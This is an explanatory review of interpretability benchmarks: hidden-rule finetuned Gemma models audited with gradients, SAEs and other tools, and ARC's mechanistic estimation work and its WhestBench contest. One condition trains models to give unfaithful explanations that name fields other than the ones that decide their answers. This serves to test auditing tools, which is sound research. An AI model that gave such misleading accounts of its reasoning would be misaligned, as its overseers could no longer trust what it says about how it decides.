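Zhong and colleagues therefore controlled each model's explanation of its rule. They trained 720 models, 20 for each combination of three scenarios, four rule sizes and three kinds of explanation. The scenarios are buying a car, choosing a film and judging whether a request to an AI system violates a policy. Each scenario has five fields that take one of two values and five that take whole numbers.

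A rule is a decision tree in which every path tests the same one to four fields, once each. A tree with three fields therefore contains seven questions, and the order of the fields and the numerical thresholds can differ between branches. The training records appear in about 1,000 wordings, and the test uses a wording absent from training, which makes it harder for a model to pass the 95% accuracy check by relying on the format. The prompt omits the rule because a tool could simply read it there, although including it would have been easier.

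The correct answer is always part of the training text. What follows it depends on the condition:

| Condition | What the model learns to write after its answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing | "yes" |
| Faithful | The fields and values that decided the answer | "yes, because logging = Off" |
| Unfaithful | A reason from a second tree that shares no fields with the true one | "yes, because tool access = Enabled" |

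All agents receive the same ten answered records, chosen at random. GPT-5.1 writes the rule and GPT-4.1 applies it to the other 90 records. The "examples only" agent receives only the ten answered records and serves as the black-box baseline. The "asks the model" agent also sees up to ten tokens of the model's continuation after "yes, because" or "no, because".

The white-box agents receive one tool's output on the same ten records instead:

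- The gradient tool measures how strongly the gap between the scores for yes and no responds to each token of the input, and adds up the results for each field. Relevance patching (RelP) does the same with modified rules for passing the gradient back through the network.
- The logit lens applies the network's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, which gives a list of likely words for each layer.
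- The SAE tool lists the dictionary entries that most affect the answer, with a short description of each. The entries come from GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2.
- The circuit tracer gives a graph of features, from the input tokens to the answer, and the strength of the connections between them.

Another baseline, tree voting, uses no language model. It draws 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that disagree with any of the ten answers, and lets the rest vote on each new record. Unlike the other agents, it starts with the information that the rule is a tree.

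The table gives average accuracy on the held-out records, in percent, and the F1 score for naming the right fields:

| Agent | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful | Field F1, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Tree voting | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 |
| Asks the model | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
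| SAE | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Circuit tracer | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |

The 90% confidence intervals for accuracy are about ±2 points. Asking the model worked best when its explanations were faithful and did slightly worse than the baseline when they were unfaithful, so the training did control what questioning could reveal. Even a faithful explanation covers only the branch that one record follows, which helps explain why this agent's accuracy was only 82%.

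When explanations were absent or unfaithful, the two gradient methods beat the baseline by about 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, the SAE and the circuit tracer gave no reliable benefit in any condition. Zhong and colleagues found a similar ranking in all three scenarios and with different numbers of example records.

The formula measures what a tool adds for an agent that already has the explanation. The results in the faithful condition don't quite measure this, because no white-box agent in the table receives an explanation. They compare a tool with an explanation instead. This matters less for models without explanation training, which mostly give no reasons or invented ones, although Zhong and colleagues note that asking them sometimes yields relevant information.

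### How much the gradients add

RelP's advantage is smaller over tree voting than over the baseline. Tree voting uses only the ten records, yet it beat GPT-5.1 with the same records by 2 to 3.5 points. GPT-5.1 therefore missed some of what the records show, and a tool could have helped just by making up for that. RelP beat tree voting by 2.6 points without explanations and by only 0.2 with unfaithful ones. The plain gradient tool was slightly ahead of tree voting in the first case and slightly behind it in the second.

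In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in GPT-4o. Its descriptions of hidden programs and formal languages stopped improving after about ten random observations, while Bayesian inference, which weighs every candidate rule by how well it fits the data, kept improving. GPT-4o did better when it could choose further queries itself. Zhong and colleagues did not allow further queries, so their baseline measures what an agent can do with ten random records alone.

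Field F1 is stronger evidence that gradients add information beyond the examples. RelP scored 10 points higher than tree voting and 17 points higher than the baseline without explanations. Its accuracy rose much less because gradients show which fields matter but not the thresholds, which the agent has to work out from ten records.

The answer key for this score comes from the trained model. Zhong and colleagues change one field at random 10,000 times and count it as relevant if the model's answer changes more than 1% of the time. This avoids penalising a tool when the model departs from the planted tree. It also suits gradient methods, which estimate how the output responds to changes in the input. The logit lens and SAEs, by contrast, were designed to show what the activations represent, and a model can represent a field without using it.

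### What the tools' scores depend on

Zhong and colleagues argue that this distinction explains their results. To test this, they took the 80 car-buying models without explanations and reduced each tool's output to one score per field. For gradient methods, the score is the sum over the field's tokens. For the logit lens, it is the score of the field's name as a possible next word. For SAEs, it depends on how many active entries have descriptions that mention the field.

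They then asked what makes these scores vary across records and models. A score could depend on which field it belongs to, on the field's value, or on whether that model's rule uses the field. Only the last of these helps an agent find the rule. The table shows the share of variance that each factor explains, added in that order, for the five two-valued fields:

| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
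|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE, entries most specific to the context | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE, most active entries | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| SAE, entries that most affect the answer | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

For example, the average RelP score for colour was 1.8 in models whose rule ignores colour and 10.0 in models whose rule uses it. Its logit lens score barely changed, from −4.2 to −3.7, while logit lens scores varied across fields from about −10 to −2 regardless of the rule. So an agent that sees a high logit lens score for price learns mainly that "price" is a likely word in a text about cars.

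A second check measured, across all ten fields, how well a field's score separates models that use the field from models that don't. The average AUC was 0.90 for RelP and 0.85 for gradients. The logit lens and all the SAE versions were at chance, with AUCs of 0.50 or 0.51.

The explanation fits the logit lens well but fits the last row of the table less well, because none of the three factors explains much there. The entries that most affect the answer have descriptions such as "scientific terminology and references", which almost never mention a car's features. Some of these entries might still track a field that the rule uses, but a score based on their descriptions would miss it. The result therefore counts against the combination of entries and descriptions, which is also what the agent received.

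### Whether the agent or the dictionary is at fault

A tool's output might contain the answer in a form that the agent can't use. *AuditBench* calls this the "tool-to-agent gap". It probably doesn't explain the logit lens's poor results, because the field scores were useless even in the AUC check, which involved no agent. We can conclude less about the circuit tracer, which Zhong and colleagues left out of both analyses. The tracer's graph shows how strongly one feature promotes or suppresses another, so it should contain information about the decision itself. But the agent received up to about 200,000 tokens of the graph, even after it was filtered and cut to fit. Poor presentation could well explain the tracer's low scores, and computing a per-field score from the graph would help test this.

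Zhong and colleagues also tried to find a better agent by automated search. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent about 25 hours rewriting the prompts and combining tools, and tested 78 versions. The best one reached 82.7% on the car-buying models, compared with 80.7% for RelP alone, and its lead in the other two scenarios was 1.4 points. Several of the improvements, such as listing simple rules that fit the ten records, did not use the network's internals. Using SAE features, attention weights and probes did not help. However, the search started from an agent that already had gradients, so these tools had to improve on an agent with both gradients and examples, not one with examples alone.

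Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *Would this change your answer?*, which used ordinary models with no planted rule. An agent read a conversation and predicted whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour, and the researchers checked the prediction by making the edit. They tested whether SAEs and two newer tools, which describe activations in words or answer questions about them, improved the predictions. None of the three did, even when they tried models from three companies as the agent, and an overnight search for better prompts and settings did not help.

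The agent did use the tools' outputs, which changed its answers sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. The outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit targeted and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. For the tool that describes activations in words, Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. This agrees with the explanation in *Pando* that such tools show what a model represents and not what drives its answer. Karvonen and colleagues did not include gradient methods, so their results do not test the other half of that explanation.

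The dictionaries may also be part of the problem. GemmaScope's SAEs learned their entries from Gemma 2 before Zhong and colleagues finetuned it. If finetuning created a new direction for "buy this car", no entry would match it. Finetuning adjusted only the query and value matrices, so it may instead have kept the old features and changed only which of them attention carries to the answer. In that case, an SAE could correctly report the same features for every rule.

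As a partial check, Zhong and colleagues mixed general text into the finetuning data to keep the activations closer to those the dictionaries were trained on. They did this for car-buying rules with up to three fields:

| Agent | No mixing | Instruction data | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 87.6 | 86.3 | 87.0 |
| SAE | 80.8 | 82.5 | 80.1 |
| Logit lens | 80.0 | 81.9 | 82.8 |
| Examples only | 80.3 | 83.0 | 78.4 |

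They conclude that mixing does not significantly help the other white-box tools. That seems right for the SAE, which stayed within 2 points of the baseline. The logit lens was 4.4 points above the baseline with web text and 1.1 below it with instruction data, but with 60 models in each column, either difference could be noise. The training recipe may still matter for the logit lens. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that the tool's success on retrained *Pando* models varied with how well the models had kept their general abilities.

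Mixing in other text can't add a missing entry to a dictionary. The direct test would be to train new SAEs on the finetuned models. Zhong and colleagues decided against this because of the cost, and because SAEs trained on relevant records could give the agent extra examples of the model's answers. Training them on general text alone would avoid this problem, but might not produce an entry for a decision that arises only in records about cars. Their negative result for SAEs therefore applies to ready-made dictionaries, which an auditor with a limited budget is also likely to use.

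## Random and tiny networks scored by predicting their output

In *Pando*, a tool does well if its output helps someone predict a network's answers to particular records. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, instead asks methods to work out a single number from a network's weights, such as the network's average output or its accuracy over all inputs of some kind. The builder doesn't need to plant a rule, a feature or a circuit, because anyone can get close to the correct answer by running the network on enough random inputs.

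A method could also estimate the average output by running the network on random inputs, but we would learn nothing about the network's inner workings. ARC therefore compares each method with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. If the output has variance V across inputs, the average of N random runs has an expected squared error of V/N. A method must do at least as well with the computation used for those N runs.

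### What counts as a mechanistic estimate

ARC wants what it calls mechanistic estimates, which come from reasoning about the weights. The term has no formal definition, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) gives the working one, which is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This rule also covers parts of the network, so an estimator may not treat two neurons as correlated in general just because they were correlated on 100 inputs.

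An example adapted from Eric Neyman, in *ARC progress update*, shows how strict mechanistic estimation is. Suppose a function has a million possible inputs, a crude analysis suggests that its average output is 1/2, and 100 tested inputs all give 1. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator counts the 100 known outputs and keeps 1/2 for all the others, which gives 0.50005. Although this answer looks perverse, Neyman believes that if the function always returns 1, there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator should change its answer only when it has that explanation.

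Knowing a network's structure can make the probability of a very rare output much easier to estimate. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophic output is then 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one such output, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about a million.

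The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always keep up with sampling. For every architecture there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights a short explanation of them, such that the estimator, given both,

- takes no longer than N runs of the network,
- has an expected squared error of about V/N or less, and
- is mechanistic.

The explanation doesn't have to be readable by people, and it can be as large as the network. As stated, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes this loophole by giving the network a second input, the context. The estimator has to do well on average over random contexts, and a short explanation can't list the answers for all of them.

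Neyman expects mechanistic estimates to do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, but only to match it in the worst case. For example, if a function's average depends on 1,024 effectively random bits and there is time to check only 512, a mechanistic estimator can do no better than count those and assume 1/2 for each of the rest. Its expected squared error is about 0.00012, a quarter of the 0.00049 expected from 512 random samples.

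ARC had also hoped that a stronger conjecture would hold, in which some mechanistic estimator always has a finite total squared error when its errors are added up over budgets of 1, 2, 3 and more runs. For sampling, this total is V(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit. In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they checked in the proof language Lean. It disproves a version of the conjecture that counts queries, and they consider the main version, which counts computing time, very likely false too. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, but ARC has lost a possible way to replace the undefined word "mechanistic" with a purely formal test. The test would have been imperfect anyway, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods,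 which run the network on evenly spread inputs, often beat random sampling in the same way and are not mechanistic.

### A network with ten parameters

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent networks without constant terms. They start with a hidden state h of zeros and update it for each number x in turn:

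h ← ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x).

At the end, W_oh h gives one score per position, and the highest score is the answer.

The smallest of these networks has two hidden units and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it has 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 weights. The second-largest of two numbers is just the smaller one. ARC wrote a perfect version by hand, with these weights:

| Matrix | Unit or position 0 | Unit or position 1 |
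|---|---|---|
| W_hi | 1 | −1 |
| W_hh | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| W_oh | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

After the first number, the units hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀), whose difference is x₀. After the second, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The scores are x₁ − x₀ for position 0 and x₀ − x₁ for position 1. For inputs 3 and 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks position 0.

Once its units are rescaled, the trained network has the same pattern of signs, but the sizes of its weights are a little off. To find out how much this matters, let Δ be the score for position 1 minus the score for position 0. It should be positive exactly when x₀ is larger than x₁. Because the network contains only ReLUs and no constants, the plane of possible inputs splits into six wedges that meet at the origin, and in each wedge

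Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

with its own positive a₀ and a₁. In four of the wedges, it is enough to check which coefficient is larger to prove that Δ always has the right sign. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where Δ should switch sign. It switches in exactly the right place only if a₀ = a₁, and in the trained network they agree to about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

A relative difference of δ tilts the switching line by about δ/2 radians. This happens on both sides of the origin, and normally distributed inputs fall in all directions equally often, so the error rate is

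2 · (δ/2) / 2π = 1/(2π · 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000.

That is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

ARC also uses a second measure, surprise accounting, because a small error does not by itself show that the network has been understood. This measure adds up, in bits, how surprising the network's accuracy remains given the explanation and how surprising the explanation's own checks were. A check with two equally likely outcomes adds one bit.

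| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in four of the wedges | 4 |
| Agreement to one part in 2¹¹ in the other two wedges | 22 |

The total is 40 bits, with almost nothing left over because the calculation was nearly exact. ARC calls a network fully understood when the total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it. It thinks 40 plausibly meets this standard, because training probably had to make the two pairs of coefficients nearly equal, but it did not measure the optimisation. The only firm figure is an upper limit set by the storage for the weights, which would be 320 bits for ten 32-bit numbers.

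The score avoids a problem that Méloux and colleagues found in their XOR networks, where tens of thousands of explanations fitted equally well. Two explanations that lead to the same accurate number using the same amount of compute receive the same score.

### Why 432 parameters resist

Checking every wedge is brute force, and the number of linear pieces grows exponentially with the length of the list. For a 32-parameter network that reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate, ARC could still reduce the work by using approximate symmetries. The estimate roughly matches sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network.

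The next one it studied closely has 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers and gets 95.3% of answers right. Brute force is hopeless here, so ARC looked for features in the hidden state. It found two units that between them track the largest number so far, using the identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b.

Three more units build on these. Two of them compute the largest number so far, with one position left out, minus the latest input. Such features are useful for this task because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC built a network by hand with all ten of these features and 22 hidden units, and it is 99% accurate.

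The features make sense and the reconstruction of the algorithm works, which would count as a success in much of interpretability research, but neither yields the 95.3% figure. The other 11 units are mostly densely connected, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's units to those of the hand-built one. Its descriptions of the five units are approximations whose errors it hasn't tracked, and those errors matter more as the units get more complex.

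Sampling is also hard to beat. One run of this network takes about 3,000 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 30 million, which a laptop can do almost instantly. Those runs estimate the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A single guess could do better by luck, so ARC proposes averaging the squared error over many copies of the network with noise added to the weights, or over networks trained from different random seeds. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if a mechanistic estimate matched sampling on this network.

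### Following cumulants through a random network

ARC has got further with much larger networks that nobody has trained. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study a network with L hidden layers of n neurons each,

output = W_{L+1} ReLU(W_L … ReLU(W₁x) … ).

The weights are drawn independently with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs are independent standard normals. The algorithm receives one particular set of weights and has to estimate the network's average output over all inputs. Averaging over the weights as well would trivially give zero, because the final weights are as likely to be negative as positive.

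Their method, cumulant propagation, passes a summary of the activations' distribution through the network and never runs an input. The first cumulants are the means, and the second are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from it. A network with two neurons per layer shows the procedure with means and covariances only:

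1. The inputs x₁ and x₂ have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.
2. The first weights give z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. Both have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6.
3. ReLU turns them into h₁ and h₂, each with mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. Their covariance is 0.180.
4. The next weights give v = h₁ − h₂, with mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 · 0.180 = 0.322.
5. If v were normal, the mean of ReLU(v) would be 0.399 · √0.322, or about 0.227.

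The true mean is 0.178. The estimate is too high because v is far from normally distributed. About 35% of the time, both neurons are off and v is exactly zero. Higher cumulants measure such departures from normality. The third is zero here because v is symmetric, so a correction would have to start with the fourth. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of small contributions, so its distribution is much closer to normal and the method is more accurate.

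The weight steps are exact at every order, apart from rounding. The ReLU step needs an approximation, and Wu and colleagues use a series expansion. For two normal variables with variance 1 and covariance c, the covariance after ReLU is

0.25c + 0.080c² + 0.0066c⁴ + …

Covariances between different neurons in a wide network are typically around 1/√n, so a few terms of the series are enough. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so cutting the series short would leave an error that doesn't shrink either. The algorithm therefore separately handles terms in which the same neuron appears more than once, for instance by computing normal variances exactly.

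The user picks K, the highest order of cumulant to track. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a squared error of ε², and each run takes about n² operations, so the total is of order n²/ε². The basic version of cumulant propagation needs a similar number of operations. For K ≥ 3, the table of Kth-order cumulants can be compressed from n^K entries to n^(K−1), and using this compressed form reduces the number of operations to order n/ε², a factor of n fewer than sampling.

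The proof assumes that the depth stays fixed as the width n grows, that the activation functions are polynomials (which ReLU is not), and that ε² is of order 1/n² or smaller. Ignoring constants, the last condition means that the estimate for a network 256 neurons wide has to be at least as accurate as one from about 65,000 random runs. The proof doesn't guarantee the factor of n for cruder estimates.

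In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of cumulant propagation beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. They sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the floating-point operations (FLOPs) for the same error. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that they often took longer to run because nobody had optimised them for the hardware. ARC cares most about rare events. N random runs provide almost no information about an event much rarer than 1/N. With about the same number of operations, cumulant propagation sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N to within 30%.

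### The WhestBench contest

Depth is the method's weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the output's variance, is at most

c_K (L/n)^K,

where c_K depends only on K. To find better methods, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd ran the White-Box Estimation Challenge, or WhestBench, from May to October 2026. The task was to estimate the average activation of each neuron in the last layer of a random ReLU network.

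| Round | Width n | Hidden layers L | L/n | FLOP budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 0.031 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 0.125 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 0.0156 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

The budgets grew with the networks so that each allowed about 65,000 random runs in every round. The reference answers also come from sampling, with a billion runs per network. AIcrowd's *ground truth* page estimates that even a perfect method would show a squared error of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ as a result.

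An entry's score was its squared error times the share of the budget it used, with a minimum multiplier of 0.1 in the later rounds. With plain sampling, doubling the number of runs halves the squared error but doubles the share of the budget used, so improving the score requires a better method.

ARC allowed any method but strongly expected the best ones to be mechanistic. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, found instead that improved forms of sampling were well ahead. The advantage of ARC's third-order method had shrunk from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32 layers, because small errors in each layer's mean accumulate from layer to layer.

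One of the strongest published entries, skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), used no random numbers. It ran the network on a fixed, evenly spread set of directions and scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling. It only had to vary the direction of the input because a ReLU network without constant terms doubles its output when its input doubles, so the average over input lengths has an exact formula. By Winer's definition this method isn't mechanistic, because it still depends on the tested directions being representative of the rest. *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* describes a Phase 1 entry that never ran an input through the network and had a squared error about 60 times higher than skye_nygaard's.

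The survey does not cover the methods behind the top leaderboard entries, because those entries came with no description. Their errors were around a hundred times lower than that of the best published entry. But AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) says that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers made the networks wider and shallower for Phase 2 to make cumulant methods more competitive.

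L/n fell from 0.125 to 0.0156, a factor of 8, so under the conjectured formula the bound on the error falls by a factor of 8³ = 512 at K = 3. Sampling gained nothing comparable, because the budget still allowed the same number of runs. Phase 2 therefore tests mechanistic methods where theory already predicted an advantage for them, and its results can't show whether they now match sampling on deep, narrow networks.

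*Everything we tried*, by a contestant called 504aldo, describes a third-order cumulant method that scored about 200 times better than plain sampling on the new networks. ARC's published version takes about 30n³L² operations, or 3.7 times the Phase 2 budget, so most of the work went into reducing that number. On 10 September this entry was tenth on the public leaderboard, with a squared error of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ using a quarter of the budget. The leaders had slightly lower errors and used about 15% of the budget. The public leaderboard does not decide the prizes. Submissions closed on 17 October and the winners were due on 15 November, after a final run of each team's chosen entry on networks that no contestant had seen.

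### Metering the computation

A score based on error and compute is reliable only if the compute is counted accurately. WhestBench used flopscope, a replacement for the numerical library NumPy that counts every operation it performs. In Phase 1, contestants could also compute outside flopscope, and AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* rules converted the time this took into operations at an unfavourable rate. An entry that went over budget on a network received the error of an all-zero prediction for that network.

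ARC warned at the contest's launch that the counter was "definitely hackable", for example by altering counts held in memory. The Phase 2 rules blocked several ways to hack it. All computation had to go through flopscope, and contestants could no longer use compiled code, threads or their own copy of NumPy. Everything else an entry did, such as looping and bookkeeping, had to take no more than 0.4 seconds per network. Every submission went through automated checks, and people reviewed the cases that these and further AI-assisted checks left unresolved.

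Even honest contestants can lower their scores without learning anything about the network. 504aldo reduced compute use from 37% to 25% of the budget, at the same error, mainly by switching to Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices with fewer operations. The organisers confirmed that this was allowed.

Another of 504aldo's improvements is harder to classify. Tracking fourth cumulants properly would have taken too much computation, but one part of them was roughly proportional to the covariances, with a single constant per layer. Using this shortcut halved the error with almost no extra computation. 504aldo fitted the constants to eight public networks and doesn't know why the relation holds. A method that uses such a regularity gets full credit in the scoring whether or not anyone can explain it. The Alignment Research Center awards a separate prize for the best algorithmic idea, and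 its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or on fine-tuned constants.

### The objection that random weights contain nothing to find

Interpretability tools are meant to uncover what a network has learned, but a random network has learned nothing. ARC researchers Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* that related problems with random parameters need no explanation, because none of the parameters are learned. In terms of the matching sampling principle, WhestBench tests the estimator but not the search for an explanation.

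In its reply, ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so random networks are the base case. The inductive step would update the estimate each time training changes the weights, and ARC expects that to be much harder. Cumulant propagation starts from a normal distribution and tracks the lowest-order departures from it, but training can make particular higher-order departures important, so the estimator would need advice about which ones to track. ARC has suggested treating the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, although it doubts this works as stated.

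ARC also argues that trained networks keep much of the disorder of random ones. An analysis of a trained network often explains only part of a behaviour, and it is hard to know how much the messy remainder matters. A good method for random networks might handle that remainder. This is a reasonable argument for starting with random networks, but it doesn't show that the inductive step is possible. One reason for doubt is that ARC has no estimate that matches sampling even for the 432-parameter network, whose task is simple.

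A contest on trained networks would answer the objection more directly, but the organisers worry that contestants could train many similar networks, measure their average outputs and fit a predictor that estimates the average output directly from the weights. Such a predictor could be hard to beat, and it would not have to analyse how any of the networks work.

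## How rule complexity, label balance and data coverage limit a test

WhestBench's organisers changed which methods could do well by making the networks wider and shallower, and the density of planted features affects how SAEs rank. The builder of a hidden-rule test makes choices with similar effects when deciding how complex the rule is, how often each answer occurs and which cases appear in the data. A bad choice can hide a real difference between two tools, or leave the network following a different rule from the one in the answer key.

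### Rules that are too easy or too hard

Zhong and colleagues gave each hidden rule a depth from 1 to 4, which is the number of fields the tree tests on the way to an answer. They stopped at 4 because their agents' scores level off there. The table shows accuracy on new records, then the F1 score for naming the right fields, both in percent, for models without explanations. The nearest-neighbour baseline copies the answer from the most similar of the ten answered records, without inferring a rule.

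| Agent | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 96.6 / 98.6 | 90.4 / 90.2 | 70.9 / 67.9 | 60.8 / 56.7 |
| Gradient | 96.6 / 97.5 | 87.7 / 83.7 | 68.5 / 64.9 | 58.6 / 48.3 |
| Tree voting | 97.3 / 93.0 | 86.6 / 76.2 | 66.2 / 57.8 | 58.2 / 45.0 |
| Examples only | 94.4 / 92.5 | 83.9 / 75.5 | 64.5 / 44.5 | 57.2 / 34.0 |
| SAE | 94.1 / 91.7 | 81.3 / 72.3 | 65.9 / 50.6 | 58.0 / 38.0 |
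| Nearest neighbour | 72.8 / – | 67.4 / – | 61.1 / – | 59.0 / – |

At depth 1, ten examples are nearly enough to find the rule. The examples-only agent scores 94.4%, a ceiling effect that leaves even a perfect tool only 5.6 points to add. At depth 4 there is a floor effect, with every agent scoring between about 57% and 61%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Copying the nearest record works better there than most attempts to infer a rule. RelP's lead over the examples-only agent is 2.2 points at depth 1, about 6.5 at depths 2 and 3, and 3.6 at depth 4. The overall average of 4.7 understates how much RelP helps at depths 2 and 3, where a tool can make a difference.

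The F1 scores suggest that RelP still helps on complex rules, although accuracy alone might suggest that it stops working. Its F1 lead in naming fields grows from 6 points at depth 1 to about 23 at depths 3 and 4. At depth 4, 81% of the fields that the RelP agent names are right, but it names only 46% of the relevant ones. Some of the omissions may come from the prompt, which tells GPT-5.1 to be as concise as possible and to use Occam's razor, advice that suits a one-field rule better than a four-field one.

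### What ten answers can reveal

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so ten answers carry at most ten. We can compare this with the information needed to specify a rule. Leaving thresholds aside, someone has to name the rule's fields and give the answer at each leaf, which is the end of one path through the tree. A tree of depth d has 2^d leaves, so

bits = log₂(ways to choose d fields from ten) + log₂(ways to label the leaves).

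Zhong and colleagues require each rule to answer yes to between 40% and 60% of records. If all leaves are equally common, this leaves the following possibilities:

| Depth | Choices of fields | Allowed labellings | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 45 | 6 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 120 | 70 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 210 | 35,750 | 22.8 |

Without the balance requirement, the totals would be 5.3, 9.5, 14.9 and 23.7 bits. Either way, even a perfect agent could not reliably identify a rule of depth 3 or 4 from ten answers.

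A tool that names the fields supplies only some of the missing information. At depth 4, the choice of fields accounts for 7.7 bits. The leaf labels account for the other 15.1 bits, which is still more than ten answers can carry. Unknown thresholds therefore only partly explain why RelP's lead is smaller in accuracy than in F1.

### Why depth is a poor measure of complexity

The bit count assumes that every field in the tree matters, which is often false. Suppose a rule tests logging and oversight, each with two equally common values. The tree has four leaves, and balance requires two of them to say yes. There are six ways to arrange this:

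- In two, the answer depends only on logging.
- In two, it depends only on oversight.
- In two, it is the XOR of the two fields or the opposite.

So four of the six supposed two-field rules are one-field rules. The other two are as hard as a two-field rule can be, because neither field predicts the answer better than chance on its own.

Wang and colleagues call a rule's real difficulty its effective complexity. As a rough measure, they took 100 records and found the highest accuracy that any rule with a single field could reach. They did this for 80 of the car-buying models, 20 at each depth:

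| Depth | Average accuracy of the best one-field rule | Rules that one field reproduces exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 20 of 20 |
| 2 | 0.828 | 10 of 20 |
| 3 | 0.803 | 2 of 20 |
| 4 | 0.705 | 0 of 20 |

If four in six rules reduced to one field, about 13 of the 20 rules at depth 2 would do so, but the actual number is 10. Numeric fields can explain the difference. A rule that depends only on the field at the top of the tree always reduces to one field. A rule that depends only on the lower field may not, because if that field is numeric, the two branches can have different thresholds, and then no single threshold reproduces the rule exactly. Half of the fields are numeric, so if the thresholds always differ, the expected number is 10.

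The averages also don't show how much the rules vary within each depth. At depth 2, ten rules score 1.000 and the other ten average about 0.66. At depth 3, the 18 rules that don't reduce to one field average about 0.78. By this measure, the harder rules at depth 2 are more complex than the typical rule at depth 3. This variation probably also explains why the confidence intervals in *Pando* are widest at depth 2. For the examples-only agent, they are ±4.9 points at depth 2, compared with ±2.8 at depth 1 and ±2.1 at depth 4.

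Wang and colleagues give two depth-3 trees as examples. One has three fields, but its answer depends only on whether the car is used, and all nine agents they tested recovered it perfectly. In the other, brand, number of seats and price all matter. The best one-field rule for that tree is right only about 56% of the time, and the agents averaged 63%.

Zhong and colleagues write that each planted rule depends on exactly as many fields as its depth, but their sampling procedure checks only label balance, so it can accept trees with fields that don't affect the label. Their F1 score is mostly unaffected, because its answer key comes from testing the trained model, which excludes those fields. The accuracy figures have no such correction, so a result "at depth 3" is an average over rules that depend on one, two or three fields.

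### A hidden cause of misleading correlations

Effective complexity can also create a spurious correlation between two other variables. Wang and colleagues initially found that agents recovered rules more accurately from models that had kept more of their general knowledge and chat ability. The same was true of the examples-only agent, even though the model's chat ability cannot affect the ten correct answers that this agent sees.

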